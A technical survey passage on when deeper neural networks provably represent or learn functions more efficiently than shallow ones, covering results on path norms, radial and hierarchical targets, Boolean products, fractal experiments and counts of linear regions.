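*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) compares gradient descent with the tangent kernel, a linear model whose features are the network's derivatives at its starting weights. In one example, a single gradient step on a model with two parameters reaches a small squared loss, while the tangent kernel does no better than always predicting 0. The paper also gives a family of parity problems on which no polynomial-size kernel can do noticeably better than always predicting 0.

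The order of the examples can also matter. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) studies data in which a small fraction of the inputs are sparse, meaning most of their bits have the same value, and the rest are uniform. When a depth-2 ReLU network is trained on the sparse inputs first, it learns any parity of a constant number of bits to accuracy $1-\varepsilon$ in about $d/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. If the sparse fraction is small enough, standard training on the same mixture needs more steps.

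### Measuring cost by the size of the weights

In practice, networks often have more neurons than training examples, and weight decay, a common method, penalises the sum of the squared weights instead of the number of neurons. The advantage of depth then depends on how we measure the size of the weights.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, use a norm that for ReLU networks amounts to the path norm. A network's path norm is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the input to the output and adding up the products. A function's norm at a given depth is the smallest path norm with which networks of that depth and any width can represent the function or come arbitrarily close. For functions of one variable on $[-1,1]$, they prove that extra depth reduces this norm by at most a factor of 2 compared with depth 2.

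At depth 2, the cost is at least the total change in slope, because each bend requires neurons with enough combined weight to produce it. The $K$-fold sawtooth has $2^K-1$ bends strictly between 0 and 1, and the slope changes by $2^{K+1}$ at each. Its cost at every depth is therefore at least

$$2^K\,(2^K-1),$$

which is about a million for $K=10$ and a trillion for $K=20$. The proof uses a quantity that combines the total change in slope with the function's values and slopes at the ends of the interval. Applying a ReLU never increases this quantity, and neither does taking a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, so it stays bounded however many layers the network has.

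The sum of squared weights gives a very different picture. Telgarsky's network uses small weights in every layer, and their squares add up to about 385 for $K=10$ and 790 for $K=20$. The path norm is much larger because it multiplies weights from different layers. If we double every weight in a bias-free network with $K$ layers of weights, the output and the path norm grow by a factor of $2^K$, but the sum of squares only quadruples. Nakhleh and Nowak show that a depth-$k$ network whose squared weights sum to $S$ has a path norm of at most

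$$\left(\frac Sk\right)^{k/2}.$$

By this inequality, the squared weights of a depth-3 network for the 20-fold sawtooth must sum to at least about 300 million. For the sawtooth, adding depth therefore greatly reduces the required sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalizes, but barely reduces the required path norm.

Parkinson and colleagues found an exponential gap between depths 2 and 3 in the sum of squares. The gap is consistent with Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem because the target, a sawtooth of an inner product, has only $3d$ cycles. Its total change in slope along a straight line is of order $d^{5/2}$, so the lower bound that holds at every depth is only polynomial. The target is hard at depth 2 because the network must combine many directions, which a function of one variable never requires.

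The gap persists even under the path norm. The depth-3 network has squared weights that sum to order $d^{5/2}$, so the inequality above bounds its path norm by order $d^{15/4}$. At depth 2, the two measures agree up to constants once we balance the weights of each neuron, so the required norm remains exponential. Nakhleh and Nowak argue that many depth separations rely on amplification across layers. The sawtooth does, but the separation between depths 2 and 3 remains under their norm. They also note that for pyramids such as $\max(0,a-\|x\|_1)$, the minimum norm is finite at depth 3 and infinite at depth 2 when the input has at least two dimensions. Nobody knows whether more functions have a finite norm at depths beyond 3.

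The gap in representation cost also explains why a depth-2 learner needs exponentially many examples for this target. Parkinson and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1/2, a depth-2 network can fit $m$ random examples exactly at a cost of order $m^{(d+3)/(d-1)}$, only slightly more than $m$ in high dimensions. A depth-2 learner that favors small weights will find a fit whose cost is no higher. Every depth-2 network close to the target has exponential cost, so with fewer than exponentially many examples, the learner's fit costs too little to be close to the target and has a large error on new inputs. They also prove that, on their product of spheres, if polynomially many examples are enough for a learner of this kind at depth 2, they are also enough at depth 3.

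## Input distributions under which deeper networks provably learn more

Proving that depth helps training requires showing that a gradient-based method finds good weights for the deeper network and that a shallower network cannot match the result. The target must therefore be hard for the shallow network but learnable by gradient descent on the deeper one, which excludes the sawtooth and other targets that depth-3 networks cannot approximate even weakly. The first proofs of this kind used radial targets, for which the deeper network only has to learn the length of the input and then a function of that length.

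### Radial targets

Safran and Lee trained a network on the indicator of a ball with radius between 1 and 2. The network takes a weighted sum $z$ of $r$ hidden neurons with a smooth S-shaped activation and clips it to $[0,1]$. The clip is $\max(0,z)-\max(0,z-1)$, so this is a depth-3 network with two neurons in its second hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the $r$ weights in the sum.

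Because the random neurons point in all directions, a suitable weighted sum of them is above 1 for most inputs inside the ball and below 0 for most inputs outside it. Clipping the sum to $[0,1]$ then gives exactly 1 and 0 on those inputs. Safran and Lee prove that gradient descent finds such weights and reaches squared error $\varepsilon$ with width, sample size and number of steps polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The input distribution must be radial and have a constant share of its probability within distance 2 of the origin. The probability that an input's norm exceeds $R$ may fall as slowly as $1/R$. With the stated constants, the width must be at least $12{,}000^4$, or about $2\times10^{16}$, which requires more than $10^{52}$ examples.

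The two lower bounds for depth 2 also limit training. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, which is mixed with a Gaussian, any algorithm needs exponential time to return a depth-2 network with squared error below order $1/d^4$, because the network must be exponentially wide. This holds even if the algorithm knows the radius and the distribution.

The lower bound for bounded inputs, each the sum of two independent uniform points on the unit sphere, does not rule out very large weights, so here the result covers only gradient descent. With a stable step size, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length. The loss cannot fall below zero, so $T$ steps can move the weights by a distance of order $\sqrt T$ at most, and reaching exponentially large weights takes exponentially many steps. For squared errors $\varepsilon$ below 1/400, the running time is at least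 of order

$$\exp\left(c\,\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\ln\big(d\sqrt\varepsilon+2\big),\;d\ln\Big(\frac1{d\sqrt\varepsilon}+2\Big)\right\}\right).$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$ this is only a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. It becomes exponential in $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/d^2$.

Ren, Zhou and Ge trained both hidden layers, with the cone $\max(0,1-\|x\|)$ as the target and another rescaled copy of the heavy-tailed distribution. Their first hidden layer produces a single number,

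$$F(x)=\frac1{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|w_i\|\max(0,\langle w_i,x\rangle),$$

and a few further ReLUs turn it into the output. If the directions of the $w_i$ are spread evenly over the sphere, $F(x)$ is a multiple of $\|x\|$. The network therefore computes the length almost correctly before any training, and it remains to learn the right scale, slope and threshold.

With finitely many neurons, $F$ deviates slightly from a multiple of the length, and such errors could grow exponentially during training. The proof splits the loss into two parts, one for the error that would remain if $F$ were exactly proportional to the length, and one for the deviation of $F$. The gradients of the two parts hardly interfere, so training reduces both. The first layer needs width polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, the second needs only constant width, and the training time is also polynomial. The proof follows gradient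 flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, on the exact average loss, so it does not establish how many examples are enough. The lower bound for depth 2 comes from Safran and colleagues (2019) and rules out only root-mean-square errors below order $1/d^6$.

### A quadratic feature on the sphere

Length is a special feature, because random neurons already compute it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, considered targets $g(x^\top Ax)$ whose matrix $A$ the network has to discover. Their inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. In the separation theorem, the target is

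$$\max(0,\,x^\top Ax)-c_0,$$

where half of the eigenvalues of $A$ are $1/\sqrt d$, the other half are $-1/\sqrt d$, and $c_0$ makes the mean zero.

The first hidden layer of their depth-3 network is random and stays fixed. Training takes one gradient step on the second layer's weights, which start at zero, then redraws the biases and fits the output weights on fresh examples. After the single step, the input to every second-layer neuron is, up to sampling error, a bias plus a multiple of

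$$\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x')\,K(x,x')\big],$$

where $f$ is the target and $K(x,x')$ is the average product of a random first-layer neuron's outputs at $x$ and $x'$.

This average multiplies the degree-$k$ part of $f$ by a factor of order $d^{-k}$. The target is even and has mean zero, so its lowest-degree part has degree 2. At $d=100$, ignoring constants, averaging multiplies that part by $10^{-4}$ and the degree-4 part by $10^{-8}$, so $\phi$ is almost purely quadratic.

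In high dimensions, $x^\top Ax$ is nearly Gaussian as long as a few eigenvalues of $A$ don't dominate the rest, and the target has almost no correlation with quadratic functions that are uncorrelated with $x^\top Ax$. The single step therefore recovers $x^\top Ax$ up to scale, so the output weights only have to fit a function of one variable.

With $n$ examples, the squared error is at most of order

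$$\frac{d^4}{n}+\sqrt{\frac dn}+d^{-1/6},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a depth-2 network with squared error $\varepsilon$, either the width or the largest weight must be at least of order $\exp\big(C\log(d\varepsilon)/\sqrt\varepsilon\big)$. Matching the deeper network's error of order $d^{-1/6}$ therefore requires width or weights exponential in about $d^{1/12}\log d$.

This is more than polynomial, but the advantage appears only in very high dimensions. At $d=10^{12}$, $d^{1/12}$ is 10. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed error falls to 0.1 at $d=10^6$, where $d^4$ examples means $10^{24}$ examples. For any fixed error, the lower bound is again a power of $d$. A superpolynomial bound is impossible at fixed error because a polynomial of fixed degree in $x^\top Ax$ achieves constant accuracy, and a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate that polynomial.

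Nichani and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian inputs, their network learns targets $g(\langle w,x\rangle)$ from about $d$ examples. This result gives no separation, since depth-2 networks can do the same.

### Hierarchical targets under the Gaussian

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, trained all the layers on targets with several stages. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and the simplest target is

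$$f(x)=g(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_i\,P(\langle w_i,x\rangle),$$

with $p=d^\alpha$ unknown perpendicular directions $w_i$, where $0<\alpha<1$, and a polynomial $P$ of degree $k$. A depth-3 network can find the directions first, then the sum $h$, and finally the function $g$ of one variable. The theorem, which sets every $a_i$ to 1, shows that this takes slightly more than $d^{1+\alpha}$ examples for the directions, slightly more than $d^{k\alpha}$ for the sum, and very few for $g$.

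The main example has $\alpha=1/2$, $k=3$ and a hyperbolic tangent for $g$. Both of the larger sample sizes are then about $d^{1.5}$, or 32,000 at $d=1{,}000$ if we ignore constants. A depth-2 network should also find the directions with about $d^{1.5}$ examples, but it then has to fit $f$ as a polynomial in $\sqrt d$ variables without first computing $h$. Fitting the terms up to degree 3 takes about $(\sqrt d)^3=d^{1.5}$ examples, and fitting the next ones, of degree 6, takes about $d^3$, or a billion. These depth-2 estimates come from a heuristic argument about one way of training, and there is no lower-bound theorem for depth 2.

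The theorem's training procedure is also unusual. It trains the layers one after another, keeps every first-layer weight vector at length 1, and takes a single step on the second layer after rescaling the gradient by the covariance of the features. Dandi and colleagues therefore ran simulations with more ordinary training, in fairly low dimensions:

- Kernel regression, which uses fixed features, beat random performance only from about $d^2/2$ examples and never did better than the best quadratic approximation.
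- Depth-2 networks started to learn at around $d^{1.5}$ examples and did better than the quadratic approximation.
- Depth-3 networks started at the same point and reached errors below the predicted limit for depth 2. Training all layers jointly worked about as well as training them in turn.

They also measured how well the first layer aligned with the directions $w_i$ and the second with $h$. Both alignments rose at around $d^{1.5}$ examples, although more gradually than the theory predicts for very large $d$. These measurements support the proposed mechanism more directly than the errors do.

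The theorem requires that, under the Gaussian distribution, $g(z)$ correlates with $z$ and $P$ has a quadratic part. The target $\operatorname{sign}(h_1h_2h_3)$, built from three such sums, fails the corresponding condition because it is a parity of three signs and has almost no correlation with any one of the sums.

### Products of products on the Boolean cube

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, compared depths that differ by more than one layer. Their inputs are uniform on $\{-1,1\}^d$, with $d$ a power of 2, and their targets are the deep quadratic functions. For $d=8$, one of them is

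$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt3}\Big[\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8)+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8)+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big].$$

Each of the three groups contributes a third of the mean square. In general, $\log_2d$ groups contribute equally, and the products double in length from one group to the next. The pairing can differ at every level, so the learner has to discover it.

Each layer of the deep network takes as inputs the original bits and the products that the previous layer kept, and forms all products of at most two of these inputs. Training proceeds one layer at a time, with fresh examples for each layer. Within a layer, training adjusts one weight at a time to reduce the squared error of that layer's own prediction, and sets small weights to zero.

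For $d=8$, the first layer tests 28 pairs of bits. The four pairs in the target each have a correlation of 0.289 with it, and the other 24 have none. With 1,000 examples, an estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.03, so the right pairs are easy to recognise. The second layer can then multiply these pairs two at a time. Of the six possible products, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and $x_5x_6x_7x_8$ each have a correlation of 0.408 with the target, and the other four have none. The third layer multiplies these two products to get $x_1x_2\cdots x_8$, which has a correlation of 0.577 with the target.

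The same product can arise in several ways. For example, $x_2$ also equals $x_1\cdot x_1x_2$. Training one weight at a time handles these duplicates, because once the network has fitted one copy, the remaining error no longer correlates with the others.

At $d=64$, each layer has at most 8,129 candidate products, although there are $2^{64}\approx1.8\times10^{19}$ possible products of bits. If the target were only the last term, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{64}$, none of the first layer's candidates would correlate with it, as with any long parity.

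The number of examples in the theorem is polynomial, but it grows roughly like $d^{10}$ per layer. At $d=8$, ignoring the leading constant, the formula gives more than $10^{11}$ examples, even though there are only 256 different inputs.

### Why shallow networks with small norms act like low-degree polynomials

The lower bound covers networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, smooth activations such as the sigmoid, and weight matrices of small spectral norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

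If these norms are small, a neuron's input stays in an interval of width at most a power of $\log d$ for almost all random bit strings $x$. On such an interval, a polynomial whose degree is also a power of $\log d$ approximates a smooth activation very accurately. Replacing every activation with its polynomial turns the network into a polynomial in the bits. Its degree is the product of the layers' degrees, which is still a power of $\log d$ when the number of layers is fixed.

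The polynomials can be huge on the rare inputs that fall outside a window. Ren, Wang and Lee therefore choose the windows from the last layer backwards and make the earlier ones wider, so that these inputs are too rare to matter.

At least a third of the mean square of a deep quadratic function lies in products of $\sqrt d$ or more bits. These products are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree, so the network misses this part almost entirely. For large enough $d$, its mean squared error is at least 1/16, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0. The argument fails for networks with $\log_2 d$ layers because the degrees multiply too many times.

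The result depends on the limits on norms and activations. A product of $k$ bits is a parity, so $k$ ReLUs can compute it. The products in one group together use each bit once, so a depth-2 ReLU network with about $d\log_2d$ neurons (24 for $d=8$, 384 for $d=64$) computes the whole target exactly. A network with smooth activations can approximate this one using larger weights, still of polynomial size.

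However, the first weight matrix of this ReLU network has spectral norm of order $d$, while the theorem allows at most $d^{c}$, with $c$ below 0.002, for networks with one hidden layer. The separation therefore applies to networks with small norms and does not show that gradient descent fails at depth 2. The argument that gradient descent needs exponential time to reach exponentially large weights does not apply here, because it may reach norms of order $d$ in polynomial time.

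The lower bound also applies only in very high dimensions. With one hidden layer and all constants set to 1, the degree bound is $(\log d)^{12}$, which stays below $\sqrt d$ only once $d$ exceeds about $10^{49}$. However, Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained deep network into an ordinary one with about $\log_2d+3$ layers that satisfies every condition of the lower bound except constant depth.

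### Data generated by a layered grammar

Real inputs rarely consist of independent bits, and their structure can help a network learn in stages. The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates data with this kind of structure. It starts with a label and replaces it with a block of $s$ symbols, using one of $m$ rules chosen at random. It then replaces each of these symbols in the same way, and after $L$ rounds the input has $s^L$ symbols. Different symbols never produce the same block, so the input determines the label.

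Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured from experiments and heuristic arguments that a deep network needs on the order of $m^L$ examples to learn the label, while a shallow one needs about $m^{s^L}$. With $s=2$ and $m=4$, these numbers are 64 and 65,536 for $L=3$, and 1,024 and $1.8\times10^{19}$ for $L=5$.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove the first half of the conjecture in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026). They train a convolutional network with one hidden layer per level of the grammar, and each layer applies the same weights to every block. They give the network the block length $s$ but not the rules, and train it only on inputs and labels.

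Training starts at the bottom level, where the network learns to predict the label from the first block alone. Two blocks from the same symbol give the same probabilities for the label, so the layer maps them to nearly the same output. The next layer can then treat them as one symbol and repeat the process on shorter inputs.

Blocks from different symbols generally give different probabilities, but averaging over $m$ random rules at each level shrinks the difference by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. After $l$ levels the difference is about $m^{-l/2}$, and detecting it takes about $m^l$ examples. Learning the bottom level therefore takes the most data, and the total number of examples is about $m^L$, times factors polynomial in $m$, $s$, $L$ and the number of symbols. For suitable random rules, with $m$, $s$ and the number of symbols growing like the logarithm of the input length, this total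 is polynomial in the input length. The theorem doesn't give a lower bound for shallow networks, so the second half of the conjecture remains open.

### When the learner receives intermediate labels

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, removed the condition on the input distribution by giving the learner many labels for each example. The simplest labels are signs of low-degree polynomials of the input, and each of the others is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of simpler labels. The learner sees all the labels but doesn't know which are simple. The network is residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Trained layer by layer, it learns all the labels from polynomially many examples under any input distribution.

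The additional labels make a large difference for parity. If examples come with labels for the pairs $x_1x_2,x_3x_4,\dots$, for the products of four bits, and so on, then every label is a product of either two bits or two simpler labels. The theorem then covers the parity of 64 bits under the uniform distribution. With only the final label, gradient descent would get almost no signal. Daniely argues that people supply many such intermediate labels when they annotate data.

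Even in the most favourable case, with a million examples, the theorem's construction needs 510 residual layers for each level of the hierarchy. Daniely says that some of these hierarchies require polynomial depth, because any polynomial-size circuit can be made into a hierarchy by treating every gate as a label. However, the theorem does not prove a lower bound for shallower networks. Proving one for constant-depth networks with no limit on their weights would settle an open problem about threshold circuits.

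### What early layers can detect

Except in Daniely's theorem, the learner receives only the final label. In these cases, training succeeds because part of the target is simple enough for an early layer to compute or detect before the later layers have learned anything.

| Result | Input distribution | What the early layers provide | Lower bound for shallower networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and Lee | radial, heavy-tailed or bounded | random features of the length | depth 2, with small errors or for gradient descent only |
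| Ren, Zhou and Ge | radial, heavy-tailed | length | depth 2, with errors below order $1/d^6$ |
| Nichani and colleagues | uniform on a sphere | $x^\top Ax$ | depth 2, if the error shrinks as $d$ grows |
| Dandi and colleagues | standard Gaussian | relevant directions | heuristic |
| Ren, Wang and Lee | uniform on the Boolean cube | products of two bits | constant depth, with small norms |
| Ren, Dandi and colleagues | random hierarchy model | blocks with the same meaning | conjecture |
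| Daniely | any | simple labels supplied in training | none |

In high dimensions, the quadratic function $x^\top Ax$ alone accounts for about 73% of the variance of the target $\max(0,x^\top Ax)-c_0$, so it can give an early layer a strong signal. By contrast, the square-wave version of the sawtooth barely correlates with any slowly changing function under the uniform distribution, which leaves an early layer with almost no simpler component to learn first.

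Both the target and the input distribution affect whether a simpler part of the target is detectable. If $A$ is diagonal, then $x^\top Ax$ is zero everywhere on $\{-1,1\}^d$, because each $x_i^2 = 1$ and the entries of $A$ sum to zero. The target that separates depths 2 and 3 on the sphere is then constant on the Boolean cube.

A change of distribution can also hide the simpler part while the target still varies. For $d=4$, a deep quadratic function is

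$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4)+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

Under the uniform distribution, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ each have a correlation of 1/2 with $f$. Under a different distribution, both products equal 1 with probability 3.0%, each of the other three combinations of their values has probability 32.3%, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ are still independent fair coin flips. The average of $f$ is then −0.5 whether $x_1x_2$ is 1 or −1, and the same holds for $x_3x_4$. Once the network has fitted the mean of $f$, its first layer learns no product of two bits, so the next layer has none to combine into the product of all four.

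## What experiments with trained networks show

The learning proofs in the previous section often need unusual training procedures, such as training one layer at a time. Experiments can use ordinary training, but they provide weaker evidence about what a shallow network could represent. A trained network may have a large error because it has too few neurons or because training failed to find good weights.

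### A ball in 100 dimensions

Safran and Shamir trained networks on the indicator of the unit ball in 100 dimensions. Each input had a uniformly random direction and a length drawn uniformly from $[0,2]$, so about half of the inputs were inside the ball. They used 500,000 training examples and 50,000 validation examples. They trained one depth-3 network, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons, and four depth-2 networks, whose hidden layers had 100, 200, 400 and 800 neurons.

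The depth-3 network did clearly better than all the others, even though it had only about 10,000 parameters and the widest depth-2 network had 80,000. Widening the depth-2 network from 100 to 200 neurons helped much more than going from 200 to 400 or from 400 to 800.

This experiment does not test their theorem, which uses heavy-tailed inputs and rules out only squared errors below order $1/d^4$. At $d=100$, this threshold is about $10^{-8}$, ignoring constants, while an error of 1 on a single validation example gives a mean squared error of $2\times10^{-5}$. Depth-2 networks of polynomial width can reach any constant accuracy under the experiment's input distribution.

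The gap may simply reflect how easily a depth-3 network can apply a threshold to an estimate of the length of $x$. For these inputs, $\sum_i|x_i|$ is proportional to the length to within about 3%, and 200 neurons can compute it. A depth-2 network can compute any linear function of this sum, and the best one has a squared error of about 0.063, compared with 0.25 for the constant 1/2. With two more neurons, a depth-3 network can apply a steep threshold to the sum, which lowers the error to about 0.01.

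### Coarse and fine detail in fractals

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, designed a test in which the target stays the same and only the input distribution changes. Their targets are fractals. Take the cube $K_0=[-1,1]^d$ and $r$ affine maps $F_1,\dots,F_r$, each of which places a shrunken copy of the cube inside it, with gaps between the copies. Then repeat:

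$$K_n=F_1(K_{n-1})\cup\dots\cup F_r(K_{n-1}).$$

The set $K_n$ consists of $r^n$ small pieces. In a fractal distribution, half of the examples are positive and lie inside $K_n$, slightly away from its boundary. The other half are negative and lie outside $K_n$.

A network of depth $2n+1$ and width $5dr$ classifies all these examples correctly. At each level it folds the $r$ copies on top of one another, much as the triangle map folds the two halves of an interval. This network depends only on $K_n$, so it stays correct no matter where outside $K_n$ the negative examples lie.

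For shallower networks, the location of the negative examples matters. Let $P(j)$ be the probability that an example is positive or lies outside $K_j$. It rises from $P(0)=1/2$ to $P(n)=1$. If $P$ rises early, most negative examples are in large gaps, and a network that recognises only the coarser set $K_j$ has an error rate of at most $1-P(j)$. If $P$ stays at 1/2 until the last level, all the negative examples are in the smallest gaps.

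In one dimension, suppose that the pieces of $K_j$ all have the same probabilities of positive and negative examples. For $st<j<n$, every network of depth $t$ and width below $r^s$ then has an error rate of at least

$$\big(1-r^{\,st-j}\big)\big(1-P(j)\big).$$

With $r=2$, a depth-2 network of 31 neurons is wrong on at least 49.95% of examples if $P(20)$ is still 1/2.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used the Cantor set to prove that gradient descent can also fail on such fine detail. The construction starts with $[0,1]$ and repeatedly removes the middle third of every interval. After $j$ steps, $2^j$ intervals remain, with a total length of $(2/3)^j$. For large $j$, a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have a bend inside any of these intervals, so the network is linear on each one.

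If all the negative examples are in the smallest gaps, each interval has equal shares of positive and negative examples, and both are distributed symmetrically about its centre. The gradient on a linear piece depends only on the averages of $y$ and $xy$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label. Both averages are zero, as they would be for random labels. The exact gradient of the hinge loss is therefore zero, and gradient descent never leaves its starting point. For other distributions, no component of the gradient exceeds $5(P(j)-\tfrac12)$.

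The guarantee requires extremely fine detail. A network of depth 77 and width 10 can represent the Cantor set with 38 levels, and the theorem gives it a zero gradient with probability at least 99%. But the smallest gaps in that set are about $7\times10^{-19}$ long, too small to resolve with double-precision numbers just below 1, which are about $10^{-16}$ apart. The theorem also covers only the exact gradient. Stochastic gradient descent does change the weights, and the paper gives an informal argument for that case. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers thought the evidence that gradient-based algorithms fail was not strong enough.

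### Training on the fractals

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on two-dimensional fractals with five levels, using 50,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. The networks had one to five hidden layers of 10 to 400 neurons and were trained for a million steps with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. They compared six distributions of the negative examples, from coarse to fine. In the coarsest, the negative examples were divided equally among the levels. The table gives the highest test accuracy across all widths.

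| Fractal | Copies per level | Depth 2, coarsest | Depth 6, coarsest | Depth 6, finest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 3 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Cantor set in two dimensions | 4 | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 5 | 76% | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek | 5 | 68% | 86% | 59% |

Depth clearly helped on the coarse distributions. For the Cantor set, a network with three hidden layers of 10 neurons reached 78% accuracy, more than a network with one hidden layer of 400. Accuracy fell sharply on the fine distributions, except for the Sierpinski triangle, which has only 243 pieces at level five.

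Networks of this size can represent the fine detail of the Cantor set, so limited capacity does not explain the drop in accuracy. One of them had an error rate of about 1% on the coarse distribution, where each level has a fifth of the negative examples. Each finer distribution puts all the negative examples at one level, which multiplies that level's weight by five, so the same network would have an error rate of at most about 5% on any of them. Training directly on the finest distribution gave only 78% accuracy.

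The second is a shortage of examples in the smallest gaps. Training on the coarse set succeeded even though it had only about 5,000 negative examples there, fewer than a fine distribution provides. The examples in the larger gaps apparently helped the network find the smaller gaps.

Sample size is a more serious concern in a later experiment on a six-level Vicsek fractal. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found that every architecture stayed only slightly above 50% accuracy on a fine distribution. This fractal has 15,625 pieces, so if the training set again had 50,000 examples, it contained fewer than two positive examples per piece.

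"Is Deeper Better Only When Shallow Is Good?" conjectures that gradient-based training fails whenever a deep network can represent the labels but shallow networks can hardly beat chance. Malach and colleagues later proved a related weak-approximation theorem in fixed dimension.

### Linear regions before and after training

Telgarsky's sawtooth shows that the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that for ordinary networks with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length and the total number of neurons.

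A neuron adds a bend wherever its input crosses zero. With standard random weights, this input changes at a moderate rate along a line through input space, so it crosses zero only a few times on average. In the sawtooth network, the input to a late layer sweeps across its whole range exponentially many times. But when Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to that network's weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

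The constant in their theorem can grow exponentially with the sum of $1/n_j$ over the hidden layers, where $n_j$ is the width of layer $j$. This sum is below 0.05 for three layers of 64 neurons each. For $K$ layers of two neurons each, it is $K/2$, so the theorem does not exclude exponential growth in networks as narrow as Telgarsky's.

They also trained networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of neurons, dipped early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data. Test accuracy was 95% to 98%. At one piece per neuron, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has about 192 pieces along a line, whereas the general upper bound is $65^3=274{,}625$.

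Results are similar for regions in more than one dimension. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that a second paper by Hanin and Rolnick bounds the average number of regions by order $(TN)^d/d!$ for $N$ neurons and $d<N$ inputs, where $T$ depends on the network's parameters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an example with two inputs, in which a random network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons has 114 regions and one with five hidden layers of 5 neurons has 110.

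In more recent measurements, training changed the number of regions considerably, though it stayed far below the theoretical limit. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted every region in the square $[-1,1]^2$ for networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on random points with random labels. The networks started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, they had about 4,200 regions when trained on 500 examples, 1,900 with 2,000 examples, 620 with 5,000 and 41 with 10,000. A general upper bound for this architecture is 148 million.

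Qi and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that training uses less of the network's capacity on more complex tasks. But the network has only about 2,300 parameters, so it probably could not memorise 10,000 random labels even with ideal training. In that case, it would be hard to improve on a nearly constant prediction, which requires few regions.

### Compact solutions that training misses

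Qi and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on piecewise linear functions of one variable. For a target with 16 pieces, the smallest network that came within 0.02 of it everywhere had 144 neurons. No network with up to 192 neurons reached this accuracy on targets with 24 or 32 pieces. A depth-2 network can match any of these targets exactly with one neuron per piece, so training failed to find even this simple shallow solution.

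Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, tested whether training could find a compact deep solution when started near one. Their first target was the parity of 16 to 128 bits, which a tree-shaped network computes by combining pairs of bits. They set the weights of a sigmoid network to this solution, added Gaussian noise and trained on uniformly random bits. With little noise, training recovered the solution. With more noise, the test error stayed high after 100,000 batches of 1,000 examples. Fixing all the unneeded weights at zero made recovery possible from somewhat further away, but training still failed from typical random initial weights.

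Uniform bits give gradient descent almost no signal about long parities, which probably explains this failure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about other inputs, such as biased bits.

Nye and Saxe's second target, the discrete Fourier transform, does not have this problem. It is a linear map of $n$ numbers, which a single layer can compute with $n^2$ connections. The fast Fourier transform computes it in several layers with only order $n\log n$ connections. They trained deep linear networks on inputs with independent, equally scaled coordinates, using exact gradients and a penalty that favours zero weights.

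With such inputs, the average error directly measures how far the network's overall matrix is from the correct one. Even so, training found the sparse weights only when it started near them. A dense network can represent the same map, so the difficulty is in finding sparse weights. The experiment tested only one penalty and one family of starting points, so other methods might still succeed.

### Starting with exponentially many regions

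One response is to build the regions into the network before training. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, did this with triangle maps whose peak can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each layer applies one such map to the output of the previous map, so a network with $L$ hidden layers has $2^L$ regions. The output is a weighted sum of the resulting waves, which generalises the formula

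$$x^2=x-\frac{h(x)}4-\frac{h(h(x))}{16}-\frac{h(h(h(x)))}{64}-\cdots$$

where $h$ is Telgarsky's triangle map. Training first adjusts only the positions of the peaks, which preserves all the regions, and then adjusts the weights freely. A condition on the weights of the sum keeps the output from becoming jagged.

Milkert and colleagues tested networks with five hidden layers of four neurons on 500 evenly spaced points in $[0,1]$. For $x^3$, the lowest squared error in 30 runs was $7.9\times10^{-8}$ with their method and $2.1\times10^{-5}$ with standard random weights. The improvement was larger for $\tanh(3x)$ and part of a sine curve. In about half of the standard training runs, the neurons became inactive and stopped learning.

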